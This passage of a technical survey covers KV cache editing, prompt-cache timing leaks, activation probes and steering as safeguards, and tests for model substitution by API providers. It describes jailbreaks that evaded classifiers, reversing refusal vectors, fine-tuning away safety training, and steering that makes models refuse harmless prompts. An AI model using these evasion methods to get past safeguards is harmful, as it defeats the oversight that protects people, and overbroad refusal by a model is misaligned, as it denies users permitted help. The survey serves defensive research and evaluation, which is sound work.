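The experiments suggest that this happens because the model had already computed during prefill whether it could cancel the order, and had stored the result in the cache entries of later tokens, especially punctuation and line breaks. Copying over the eight most influential later entries produced 74% to 79% of the effect of a full update, while copying over eight random ones produced at most 3.5%.

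Of the repairs Li found reliable, appending a short correction with the new status took the least computation. This worked about as well as reprocessing the prompt, perhaps because the correction supplied the right value, whereas Zhang and Yang's warning did not specify what to ignore. More forceful wording, which told the model to disregard its earlier conclusion, worked less well. A correction leaves the old value in the cache, so it is unsuitable for deleting confidential information.

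Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *KVEraser*, trained a small adapter to replace the deleted passage's entries with artificial ones that counteract its influence on later text. The rest of the cache stays as it was. The saving comes from the number of tokens the engine has to process. If P tokens come before the edit, processing L new tokens takes

LP + L(L + 1)/2

attention comparisons per layer and head. With 1,000 tokens before a 100-token passage and 30,000 after it, KVEraser needs about 105,000 comparisons, while reprocessing everything after the passage needs about 480 million.

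In one test, the prompt gave two different numbers for the same key, and the method had to erase the first. With KVEraser, Qwen3-8B then returned the second number almost every time, matching full reprocessing on prompts of up to 32,000 tokens. In another test, the method had to erase malicious instructions that made the model choose the wrong tool. KVEraser was 10.7 times as fast as full reprocessing, but full reprocessing restored the right choice more often. The speed gain is smaller than expected from the comparison counts because the timing includes answering the question.

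KVEraser makes more sense for removing an outdated search result than a passage that must have no further effect, because Li and colleagues acknowledge that later cache entries still reflect the erased text. They also assume that another system has already found the passage, and they tested removing only one passage at a time.

### Choosing between a fast edit and real forgetting

Removing text from the middle also moves everything after it. Many models record a token's position by rotating its key through angles that depend on the position. If an application replaces a 300-token tool result with a 20-token note, every later token moves back by 280 positions. The engine can correct the stored keys by rotating them again, because rotations add up:

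R(−280) R(i) = R(i − 280)

*Leyline* (Ma, Eitzinger and Köstler, 2026) uses this rule to let an agent edit its own cache without reprocessing the later text. Its kernel works on models that store position in a separate part of the key, as DeepSeek's do. The rotation corrects the later entries' positions, but those entries still reflect the deleted text.

Developers using Leyline choose between two modes. The default, AMORTIZE, is faster but keeps the deleted passage's influence. FORGET reprocesses everything after the edit, and Ma and colleagues intend it for confidential material or mistakes that could mislead the agent. An application that used the default mode to remove an attacker's document would reproduce the fault Zhang and Yang found.

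The default mode is useful when the model no longer needs the old text. A simple rule that shortened old tool results raised a coding agent's success rate by 14.3 percentage points on eight debugging tasks. Ma and colleagues attribute the gain to the shorter context, which they say let the model attend to the few turns that mattered.

### Restoring the complete state

In models that combine attention with recurrent layers, restoring only the KV cache leaves part of the state wrong. *Execution-State Capsules* (Su, 2026) describes an engine that keeps all the state needed to continue in fixed memory locations. The engine can copy all of this state into a "capsule" and later restore it, branch from it or roll back to it.

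On a hybrid model, restoring the attention cache without the recurrent state changed the answer from the first token onward. Restoring the capsule produced the same tokens as the original under greedy sampling. An RTX 5090 restored the capsule in under a millisecond when it was already in GPU memory. The first token arrived 3.9 times sooner than with a fresh prefill of a 2,000-token prompt, and 27 times sooner at 16,000 tokens.

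The engine is designed for one or a few users on a local device and does not use the flexible memory blocks that let vLLM serve many people at once. Zhang and Yang suggest that their repair could be built on capsules, but the application would still have to restore the right capsule whenever it rejects a branch.

### Models that revise earlier tokens

Diffusion language models make caching harder because they start with a masked answer and fill it in over many passes, not strictly from left to right. Some can also change tokens they have already filled in. Each token attends to those after it as well as those before it, so changing one token of the answer changes the keys and values of the whole text, including the prompt, leaving no part of the cache exactly valid.

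He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Archer*, accept a limited error in the prompt's entries. Their method caches the prompt, recomputes the whole answer at every pass, and refreshes the prompt's cache once a set number of answer tokens differ from those at the last refresh. If the prompt has P tokens and the answer G, and a share q of the passes are full refreshes, the estimated speed-up is

1 / [q + (1 − q) G / (P + G)]

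With 1,500 prompt tokens, 500 answer tokens and a refresh every fifth pass, generation would be 2.5 times as fast.

Across three coding benchmarks, Archer scored 33.6%, compared with 32.3% for standard decoding, and ran 2.57 times as fast on average. It was about 1.4 to 1.8 times as fast as Saber, an earlier method that lets the model revise tokens but does not cache the prompt. Waiting too long between cache refreshes lowered quality.

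This compromise allows a mild version of the rollback fault. After the model removes a token from its answer, the prompt's cached entries can still carry that token's influence into later passes until the next refresh. He et al. measured the effect on the quality of code and other answers, so their results don't establish whether it matters for safety.

### Timing differences that reveal other people's prompts

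A shared prefix cache can reveal what another customer has sent, because the engine answers sooner when it finds the beginning of a prompt in its cache. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li et al., 2025) tested 17 providers for this timing difference in September and October 2024.

One account, acting as the victim, sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. A second account then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and asked for a single token, so that the response time mostly reflected prefill. For comparison, it also sent prompts that nobody had used before. Gu's group collected 250 timings of each kind and reported caching only if a difference as large as the one between the two sets would occur by chance less than once in 100 million tests.

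"Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs" found caching at eight providers. At seven of them, including OpenAI, different customers shared a cache for at least one model. OpenAI's shared cache was for an embedding model, which turns text into vectors for search. OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared a cache only within each organisation. Both companies had documented this.

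An attacker could use the delay to test a guess, such as whether another customer had recently sent a particular document. Recovering an unknown prompt is much harder. Gu and colleagues tried to work out prompts one token at a time but could not reliably detect a single extra cached token. Each guess also puts the attacker's own text in the cache, which spoils repeated measurements. The researchers warn that the attack may be easier when only a name or account number in a known template is missing.

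Gu's group notified the affected providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as separating customers' caches or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding service before the paper came out. The audit is therefore a poor guide to which providers share caches now.

Giving each user a separate cache prevents this leak and keeps much of the benefit, since different users rarely send the same long text. A provider can also delay fast responses, which hides the cache but removes the speed advantage for customers. Operators of self-hosted servers face the same choice if some of their users should not learn what others are working on.

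A gateway that resells access to several providers could undo this separation. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) investigates this possibility for OpenRouter, which can send requests from many customers under its own credentials. A provider that separates caches by organisation might then treat all those customers as one. If so, and if the API reports the number of cached tokens, a customer could detect a match with another customer's prompt without measuring response times.

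### Why a replay can diverge

A developer who restores a generation to find out why it went wrong may get a different answer, even at a temperature of 0, as happened in Thinking Machines' Feynman experiment. This can happen because rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

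Outputs vary because the batch size changes on a shared server. The GPU itself need not behave randomly, since Thinking Machines repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times and got exactly the same result each time. Willison (2025) highlighted the Thinking Machines essay's point that services running on CPUs or on TPUs, Google's AI chips, have the same problem.

Rounding differences are usually too small to matter, but they can reverse the order of two tokens with almost equal logits. Once the model generates a different token, every later step has a different context.

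To remedy this, normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention must all add numbers in a fixed order. In the essay's speed test, the first deterministic version took 55 seconds, about twice as long as standard vLLM. Thinking Machines then improved the attention code. LMSYS built SGLang's deterministic mode on this work.

An investigator with access to the model can often avoid regenerating the answer. If the operator has logged the answer's tokens, a single prefill pass over them gives the probability of each one. Rounding may shift these probabilities slightly, but it cannot change the text, which is already fixed.

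Anyone who repeats Zhang and Yang's paired test on a busy server also needs to control for rounding, because two runs might choose different recipients due to the batch size rather than the cache. Running each version several times, or using a deterministic mode, would separate the two causes.

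## Which safeguards need the model's internal activations?

A model's activations can contain information that the text does not show. A classifier that reads only the text may miss a request disguised as a riddle, even though the model's activations already represent what the riddle refers to. A probe checks the activations for such information. Activation steering modifies the activations to change the model's behavior, and KV cache steering makes a similar change to the stored keys and values.

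| Method | Provider | Operator | Local user | Hosted caller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | On its own models | With a plug-in or a modified engine | Through a hook in Transformers or a callback in llama.cpp | Only if the provider offers it |
| Activation steering | On its own models | With a plug-in or a modified engine | Through a hook or a llama.cpp control vector | Only if the provider offers it |
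| KV cache steering | On its own models | With code that edits the paged cache | By editing the cache object in Transformers | Only if the provider offers it |
| Text classifier | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### How a linear probe works

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation vector h by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

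If the score is above a threshold, the software flags the text. Suppose a model's current activation vector has only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5). With weights of (1.5, 0.5, −2) and b = −1, the sum is 0.5 and the score is 0.62. If the threshold were 0.9, the software would not flag this text.

To find the weights, a developer runs the model on examples labelled harmful or harmless, records the activations, and fits w and b so that the scores match the labels, leaving the model itself unchanged.

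Probes add little computation because the model has already computed the activations they read. A probe that reads all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B has 131,072 weights and needs about 262,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 30,000 times as many.

### Anthropic's probe for Claude

Anthropic's earlier defence against requests for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons examined only text. One classifier checked the prompt and another checked the answer as it streamed (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers found ways around this separation. They could scatter a question across several functions in a codebase, or have the model refer to chemicals as "food flavorings" so that the answer looked harmless on its own.

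In the new system, a linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model writes. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a text classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which reads the prompt and answer together. The system then combines the two results:

z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

Each z is a raw score, before the σ function is applied. In a month-long trial, the probe escalated about 5.5% of production traffic and the system flagged 0.05%. At those rates, the classifier would read about 55,000 of every million exchanges and the system would refuse about 500.

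Training a probe to work on unfinished answers is difficult because each label covers a whole exchange. A harmful answer may open with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for rating them as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave each token a weight proportional to exp(z), where z is the token's score, so a token with a score of 3 counts about 150 times as much as one with a score of −2. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens to stop a single odd token from triggering a flag.

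Paid outside testers looked for attacks on each of the four systems being compared. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Compute relative to the first system | High-risk vulnerabilities | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
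| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is in compute. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model, compared with 23% for the system in the 2025 paper. Much of the saving comes from using the classifier on only 5.5% of traffic, and most of the rest comes from a more efficient classifier.

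The improvement in refusals is less clear. The 2025 paper reported a refusal rate of 0.38%, but the group's own version of that system had a rate of 0.073%. Both intermediate systems also had lower refusal rates than the final one. These figures include correct refusals, so they are not false-positive rates.

The security results are encouraging but are based on a single vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. At the first system's rate, testers would be expected to find about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Nobody found an attack that worked on all eight questions in an estimated 1,736 hours of trying.

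Cunningham and colleagues report that the probe, used alone, flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did. They also report that expert testers outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the system with two text classifiers, although that result does not apply directly to the probe. Software bugs created effective jailbreaks during development too, so a provider has to test the complete service as well as the classifier.

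### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and check only prompts, whereas Anthropic's system also monitors answers. Google has since deployed probes in Gemini based on this work.

Long prompts were the main difficulty. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, so an attacker can hide a short request among entire code repositories. The simplest probe averaged its scores over the whole prompt and missed 99% of long attacks. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a harmful request of 100 tokens would contribute only about 0.01% of that average.

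Using the highest score instead of the average finds the buried request, but any harmless token can then trigger the probe. One such probe caught all the long attacks but also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. As a compromise, the team's preferred probe calculates a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens, with more weight on the tokens it has learned to treat as relevant, and uses the highest of these averages.

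| Classifier | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 0.5% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Preferred probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, text only | 0.2% | 55.4% | 10.6% | 41.8% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, text only | 0.7% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

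The overall error also covers other tests and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the rewritten attacks by turning harmful requests into stories. The probe missed twice as many of these as Gemini 2.5 Flash did, but it caught more known jailbreaks and cost over 10,000 times less to run.

Kramár and colleagues also combined the probe with Flash. The system uses the probe's decision when the probe's score is very low or very high, and otherwise sends the prompt to Flash. This combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, but the error bars are wide, so the difference in accuracy is uncertain.

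Training a probe on long prompts reduced its error to 2.38% but cost 22 times as much. A better probe design trained on short prompts did nearly as well. Kramár and colleagues concede that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

### How activation steering works

Activation steering adds a vector v to the activations at one or more layers:

h′ = h + αv

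The strength α needs care, because a small value may have no effect and a large one can make the text incoherent.

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) describes how to build a vector that makes a model refuse. The researchers took instructions such as "Explain dark matter" and added either the start of a refusal ("Sorry I can't") or the start of a helpful answer ("Sure! Let me"). Combining 100 instructions with 100 such openings gave 10,000 pairs. For each layer, they averaged the activations over the added words, centred the data, and used principal component analysis to find the direction in which the activations varied most. They used that direction as the layer's refusal vector.

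Adding the refusal vector to a model's activations on every request makes it refuse harmless requests too. In one example, a steered model refused to name two countries that use the euro. Lee and colleagues therefore developed conditional activation steering (CAST), which adds the vector only when a condition is met.

The condition uses another vector, c, built from 4,050 harmful prompts and the same number of harmless ones. The engine measures how closely the current activations line up with it:

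similarity = |h · c| / (|h| |c|)

In practice, the method also applies a non-linear function to the projection of h onto c. A search over the training examples selects the layer, the threshold, and whether a value above or below the threshold triggers a refusal. On Hermes 2 Pro, an open model with 8 billion parameters, the engine checked layer 7 and added the refusal vector at the chosen layers if the value was below 0.048. In a later test of CAST, *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) used layers 15 to 23.

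With CAST, Hermes 2 Pro refused 83.3% of harmful test prompts, up from 19.3%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.0% to 2.4%. Developers can also combine conditions so that the model refuses, for example, both hate speech and requests for legal opinions. Reversing the comparison makes the model refuse everything outside one topic, which could suit an assistant meant only for health questions.

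CAST is less useful when an answer turns harmful partway through. According to *C-ΔΘ* (2026), CAST checks the condition only while the engine processes the prompt, which saves compute. If the prompt looks harmless, the refusal vector stays off for the whole answer. A probe that runs on every generated token can still detect the harmful content.

### What steering can damage

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering can fix a specific jailbreak without affecting similar harmless requests. For each model, they began with 50 prompts that had produced harmful answers. From each prompt, they created 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases and translations, and 10 harmless prompts that shared its structure or vocabulary. For example, a harmless version of a prompt about silencing a pistol might ask for five ways to make a bicycle quieter.

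The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. AdaSteer and AlphaSteer vary the steering according to the prompt.

| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Similar harmless prompts answered | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.2% | 97.1% | 68.3% |
| Steering on every prompt | 88.4% | 47.8% | 62.1% |
| CAST | 81.5% | 70.8% | 68.2% |
| AdaSteer | 88.5% | 65.3% | 62.5% |
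| AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 73.8% | 65.8% |

CAST barely changed the model's MMLU score but made it refuse over a quarter of the harmless prompts that were deliberately similar to harmful ones. A developer who tested only general ability would have missed these refusals. Most users would encounter fewer wrongful refusals, because their prompts would be less similar to harmful ones.

The damage varied between models. AlphaSteer did best on Qwen2.5 3B, which refused 92.5% of the harmful prompts and answered 94.2% of the harmless ones, though its MMLU score fell by 4.9 points. With every prompt steered, Gemma 3 4B answered only 28.4% of the harmless prompts.

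CAST can also fail on an entire subject. *AlphaSteer* (2025), which introduced that rival method, reports that models with CAST scored 0% on two maths problem sets. On Llama 3.1 8B, most of the maths prompts fell on the harmful side of the condition's threshold, so the model refused them. The small MMLU losses in PatchBench suggest this is not inevitable, but anyone using CAST should test it on the subjects their users care about.

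Conditional activation steering (CAST) may work especially poorly on small models. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, CAST lowered the MMLU score of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and made its text less fluent. On Gemma 2 2B, it left general ability intact but often failed to trigger, so it did little to reduce toxic language.

Steering can also weaken safety. Lee and colleagues removed refusals by reversing the sign of the refusal vector. They also found that when one rule removes refusals on one subject and another rule adds them on a different subject, the added refusals can become less reliable. Someone who steers a model for one purpose should therefore retest its other refusals.

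### Steering through the KV cache

KV cache steering changes stored keys and values once, after the engine has processed the prompt and before it generates the answer. In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025), the engine changes those stored for a chosen token at each layer.

The attention formula explains why the effect differs from activation steering. If the engine adds a vector δ to the value stored for token p, the attention output at a later token i changes by

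a_ip δ

where a_ip is the share of attention that token i gives to token p. At 5%, the later token receives 5% of δ. With activation steering, each token receives the full αv and passes its effects on through the cache, so they can build up as the answer grows. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* argues that a single edit avoids this build-up and makes the choice of strength less delicate.

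Changing keys is riskier because they determine where the model directs its attention. Adding κ to a token's key multiplies its attention weight, before normalisation, by

exp(q_i · κ / √d)

so even a modest change can have a large effect. In *Knowledge Packs* (2026), editing keys reduced coherence to 27%, so the experiments changed only values. Changing values in the middle third of the layers worked as well as changing them throughout the model.

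In another experiment, *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) found that scaling keys improved instruction-following more than scaling values. The experiments' results probably differ because multiplying a key by a constant preserves its direction, including the rotation that records the token's position, whereas adding another vector can disturb both.

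An edit to the prompt's cache remains after the engine rewinds the answer, so the operator has to restore the original entries or rebuild the cache to turn the steering off. Editing the cache doesn't require extra code to run during generation, which avoids the conflict between Python hooks and compiled GPU graphs.

### Adding hooks to a server

*vLLM Hook v1* (2026) describes an open-source IBM plug-in for vLLM that lets an operator save selected internal values without affecting the answer, or change them while the model runs.

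The example code in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) turns off CUDA graphs so that a Python hook can run, then saves the last row of activations. This works for one prompt at a time, but in a shared batch the last row may come from someone else's prompt.

Steering code also has to match the engine's internal layout. vLLM stores a layer's output in two parts that it adds together later, so the hook in *VERS* (2026) edits their sum. In models that divide a layer's work among several "experts", the hook has to run after the engine combines their outputs. Code that worked in Transformers may therefore steer the wrong values in vLLM without causing an error.

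With prefix caching, a probe misses the tokens in a reused prefix. If the probe uses a running average, an operator could save that average with each cache block and continue from it. This would add one stored number per block.

These methods can work on very large models if the operator modifies the engine. *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes how Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, did this for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with over a trillion parameters. The company's engineers collected 3 billion activations overnight and could steer the model while it was reasoning.

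### Hosted services that offered steering

In 2024, Anthropic offered a steering service to invited developers (The Decoder, *Anthropic's "Beta Steering API" offers developers a sneak peek*). They could strengthen some of Claude's internal features, which are directions in the activations that correspond to recognisable concepts. Anthropic said the service was not for production use and might end at any time. It does not appear to have become a regular part of Anthropic's API.

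Goodfire's Ember, a service for Llama models, gave callers the equivalent of both steering and probes. According to Goodfire's *Quickstart*, callers could search for features, change them and see which ones were active in their data. They could also build classifiers from feature activations, and Goodfire demonstrated a decision tree that used just three features of Llama 3.1 8B.

Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* suggests that a customer-service agent could offer larger discounts when the model detects that a customer is angry. Goodfire's *Our approach to safety* explains that the company removed features associated with dangerous or explicit content and filtered prompts and answers to prevent misuse of its service. Safety researchers could apply for access to the removed features.

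Goodfire announced in February 2026 that it had deprecated the API and the related demo. The notice gives no reason. Low demand may be one, since developers can often get a similar result with a prompt. The software engineer Sean Goedecke points out that companies that control a model usually train it to behave as they want instead of steering it. He also notes that only OpenAI could identify or offer steering vectors for GPT-5.5, which is a closed model.

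Providers have a security reason to keep probe scores private. An attacker who could see the score after each attempt would know whether a change to the prompt had helped, even if the system still refused. A caller of Claude sees only that the stream has stopped and, usually, a broad category for the refusal.

### Probes compared with text classifiers

For a provider, the evidence favours using both an activation probe and a text classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found that the two tended to make different mistakes, so combining them caught more attacks than either did alone. Using the probe to select which exchanges need a closer look also reduces computation.

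On a laptop, memory is a stronger reason to use a probe instead of a separate guard model. A probe for all layers of Llama 3.1 8B takes about 512 KB at four bytes per weight. Even the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream model, with 0.6 billion parameters, takes about 1.2 GB at two bytes per weight, and it has to process the conversation separately.

Text classifiers are easier to move between models than probes are. A probe's weights refer to specific positions in one model's activations, so they are useless on a different model and may need recalibrating after fine-tuning or compression. An operator who switches from Llama to Qwen has to collect new activations and train a new probe, but can keep the text classifier.

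A caller using a hosted model can run the conversation through an open model and probe that model's activations instead. This loses most of the probe's saving in compute, because the caller has to run a complete pass through the open model. The probe also measures how the open model represents the text, not what the hosted model has computed, so it is another form of text classifier. For most callers, an existing classifier such as Qwen3Guard-Stream is simpler.

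## Who can enforce a safeguard, and who can check that it ran?

The access that lets someone add a safeguard also lets them remove it. An operator who loads a token ban into vLLM can restart the server without it, and the owner of a laptop can run the same model with no probe or classifier. A customer of a hosted API cannot switch off the provider's safeguards or look inside the service to check them. The customer knows that some safeguard acted if an answer stops with a refusal, but cannot tell whether a classifier approved an answer that finishes normally or never ran.

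Callers of a self-hosted server are in the same position and have to take the operator's word that its safeguards work.

### What a provider can enforce

Every request to a hosted model passes through the provider's machines, so the provider can apply a new safeguard to all its customers at once. OpenAI automatically monitors GPT-6 Astra for misalignment, which broadly means behaviour that departs from what the developer or user intended. The monitoring is asynchronous, so it triggers alerts without delaying answers. If Astra deleted the wrong files while working as an agent, the alert might come after the files were gone. A streaming classifier can act sooner because it stops an answer midway.

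A provider can look back over past traffic only if it keeps that traffic. Anthropic requires 30-day data retention for Claude Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and makes exceptions only by express authorisation. If someone spread a dangerous project over twenty innocuous questions in two weeks, a provider with stored requests could connect the questions. It could also search for earlier uses of a newly discovered attack. Retention can also be a problem for legitimate customers. A hospital whose rules forbid outside storage of patient data would need Anthropic's permission, a different model or its own server.

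Some customers can also enforce their own rules inside Anthropic's apps. On August 5, 2026, Anthropic began a beta of inference hooks for organisations on its Claude Enterprise plan. When an employee sends a prompt in claude.ai, Cowork or Claude Code, Anthropic holds it and sends a signed request to the employer's security server. The server replies "allow" or "deny", and the model starts only after an "allow". Every denial goes into a log for the employer.

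The signature lets the server confirm that the request came from Anthropic. The employer can also choose what happens if the check fails, for example during an outage. Prompts can go through without the safeguard, or they can be blocked, which stops staff from working. Since the check comes before inference, it can stop an employee from sending a customer list to the model, but it can't catch a harmful answer. The employer can look for harmful answers afterwards by reviewing transcripts, which Anthropic's Compliance API now returns for Cowork and Claude Code, including sessions that run on employees' own computers.

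Providers weaken their own control when they let customers fine-tune a hosted model. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 120 studies of hosted models and covers attacks that remove safety training this way. The provider can still run its classifiers around the fine-tuned model. It can also withdraw a model, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.1 in August. A developer who has published a model's weights can't recall the copies.

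### What survives in open weights

Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its refusal training, either by training the model further or by editing the weights. Vauban's toolkit offers this removal alongside its defences. External classifiers and probes are even easier to avoid, since a user can choose not to install them. A developer who wants a safeguard to keep working after release therefore has to build it into the weights.

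In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues retested two early methods for making safety training harder to undo. They found that small changes to the attack, such as a different random seed, could defeat the protection.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the training data so that models would not learn the material, rather than relying on them to refuse requests about it. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered data, then attacked them by fine-tuning on text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as models with earlier defences, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

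That is a large improvement, but the attack is still cheap in computing terms. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the largest attack needed about

6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed would finish in about nine hours. An attacker would find it harder to collect 300 million tokens of relevant text and to know which of it is correct. Filtering therefore protects best against people who lack expertise, and much less against a well-funded laboratory.

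The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Filtering also suits only knowledge that a model can do without. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous pathogens, but leaving out program code to prevent harmful software would also stop the model from writing harmless software.

Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to see what an attacker might achieve. The fine-tuned version still performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. A developer can use this kind of test to learn how much harm tampering could do before deciding whether to release the weights, but the test doesn't prevent tampering.

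### Testing which model answered

A caller who relies on a provider's safeguards first needs to know that the provider is running the advertised model. Zhou and colleagues define an honest service by two conditions. For every request x in a given workload,

D(S(x), M\*(x)) ≤ ε and c(S, x) = π(τ_S(x))

Here S is the service, M\* is the model the customer is paying for, and D measures the distance between their output distributions. The tolerance ε allows for differences such as rounding. The second condition requires the charge c to match the published price π for the service's actual usage τ. Customers can't directly check the bill for hidden reasoning because they can't see the tokens to count them.

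Callers who use a reseller have good reason to check which model is answering. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting where the answers come from. They found 17 of these services in the code of 187 research papers and tested 24 endpoints at three of them. Eleven endpoints failed a fingerprint test, and three more deviated substantially from the official models. A fingerprint match with another model is evidence of substitution, but not proof. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google's API and about 37% through the shadow APIs. Harmfulness scores were sometimes slightly lower than the official model's and sometimes nearly twice as high, so a safety study that used one of these services may have measured the wrong model.

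An influential test for honest-looking endpoints came from Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*. The caller collects answers to the same prompts from the endpoint and from a trusted copy of the model, and estimates the distance between the two sets:

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

In this formula, y and y′ are two answers from the trusted copy, z and z′ are two from the endpoint, and k counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. For one-token answers, the formula reduces to Σ(p_i − q_i)², where p_i and q_i are the two models' probabilities for token i. In the Feynman example, the candidates had probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9% at a temperature of 1, and about 87%, 12% and 2% at 0.5. If a provider secretly used the lower temperature, the distance would be about 0.06.

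Two sets of answers differ a little even if they come from the same model. To allow for this, the caller can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate the distance each time. If very few shuffles produce a distance as large as the original, chance is an unlikely explanation. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as compression and watermarking. Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in summer 2024, at less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 differed from Meta's published weights.

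A dishonest provider can make the substitute harder to detect by using it for only some requests. If it answers a share s of them, the difference between the two distributions is multiplied by s, and the MMD, a squared distance, by s². At a share of 20%, the MMD is only 4% of what it would be under full substitution. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that the test did no better than chance when 20% of the answers came from a compressed version of Llama 3 70B. A provider can also recognise well-known test prompts and send only those to the real model.

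Asking a model for its name doesn't reliably show which model is running. The answer often identifies the model's family but not its size or compression, and a system prompt can change the answer to a different identity. Cai and colleagues also compared outputs from several APIs, generated with greedy decoding, with outputs from their own copies of two models. Across 100 prompts, the outputs never matched exactly, so a caller can't treat every mismatch as fraud.

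### What logprobs add

Logprobs make changes much easier to detect, because a small edit to the weights can shift a token's probability without changing which token the engine picks. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x", requested one token and compared its average logprobs over time. Rounding made the logprobs fluctuate, so the researchers used the same kind of shuffling test, which could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

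On a benchmark of slightly modified models, logprob tracking had a 91.5% chance of ranking a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one, compared with 67.0% for Gao's test. Hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, instead of $146. Over more than four months, the researchers monitored 189 endpoints and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They asked several companies about the earlier cases, and the two that replied would not share details. The method can't distinguish a new model from a new GPU routine, so a suspected change isn't evidence of dishonesty.

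Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter returned logprobs. The same group therefore developed a test that needs only the chosen tokens, described by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which the model's two leading tokens are almost tied. If their logits differ by Δ, and no other token has a realistic chance, the leading token's probability at temperature T is

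1 / (1 + exp(−Δ / T))

Suppose the two tokens are tied and a change to the model raises one logit by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, which a caller would struggle to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%. To find border inputs, the caller sends each random prompt three times at the lowest available temperature and keeps the prompts whose three answers are not all the same. For most of the commercial APIs tested, this took fewer than 1,500 requests.

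Neither test works on OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models, because they return no logprobs and don't accept a temperature near zero. A customer can still test a model using its ordinary answers. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) identifies models by how often they give each answer to trivial requests, such as naming a random number between 1 and 100. He reports that one company's flagship model was statistically indistinguishable from an open-weight Qwen model. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) uses only the reasoning summaries that some hosted models return.

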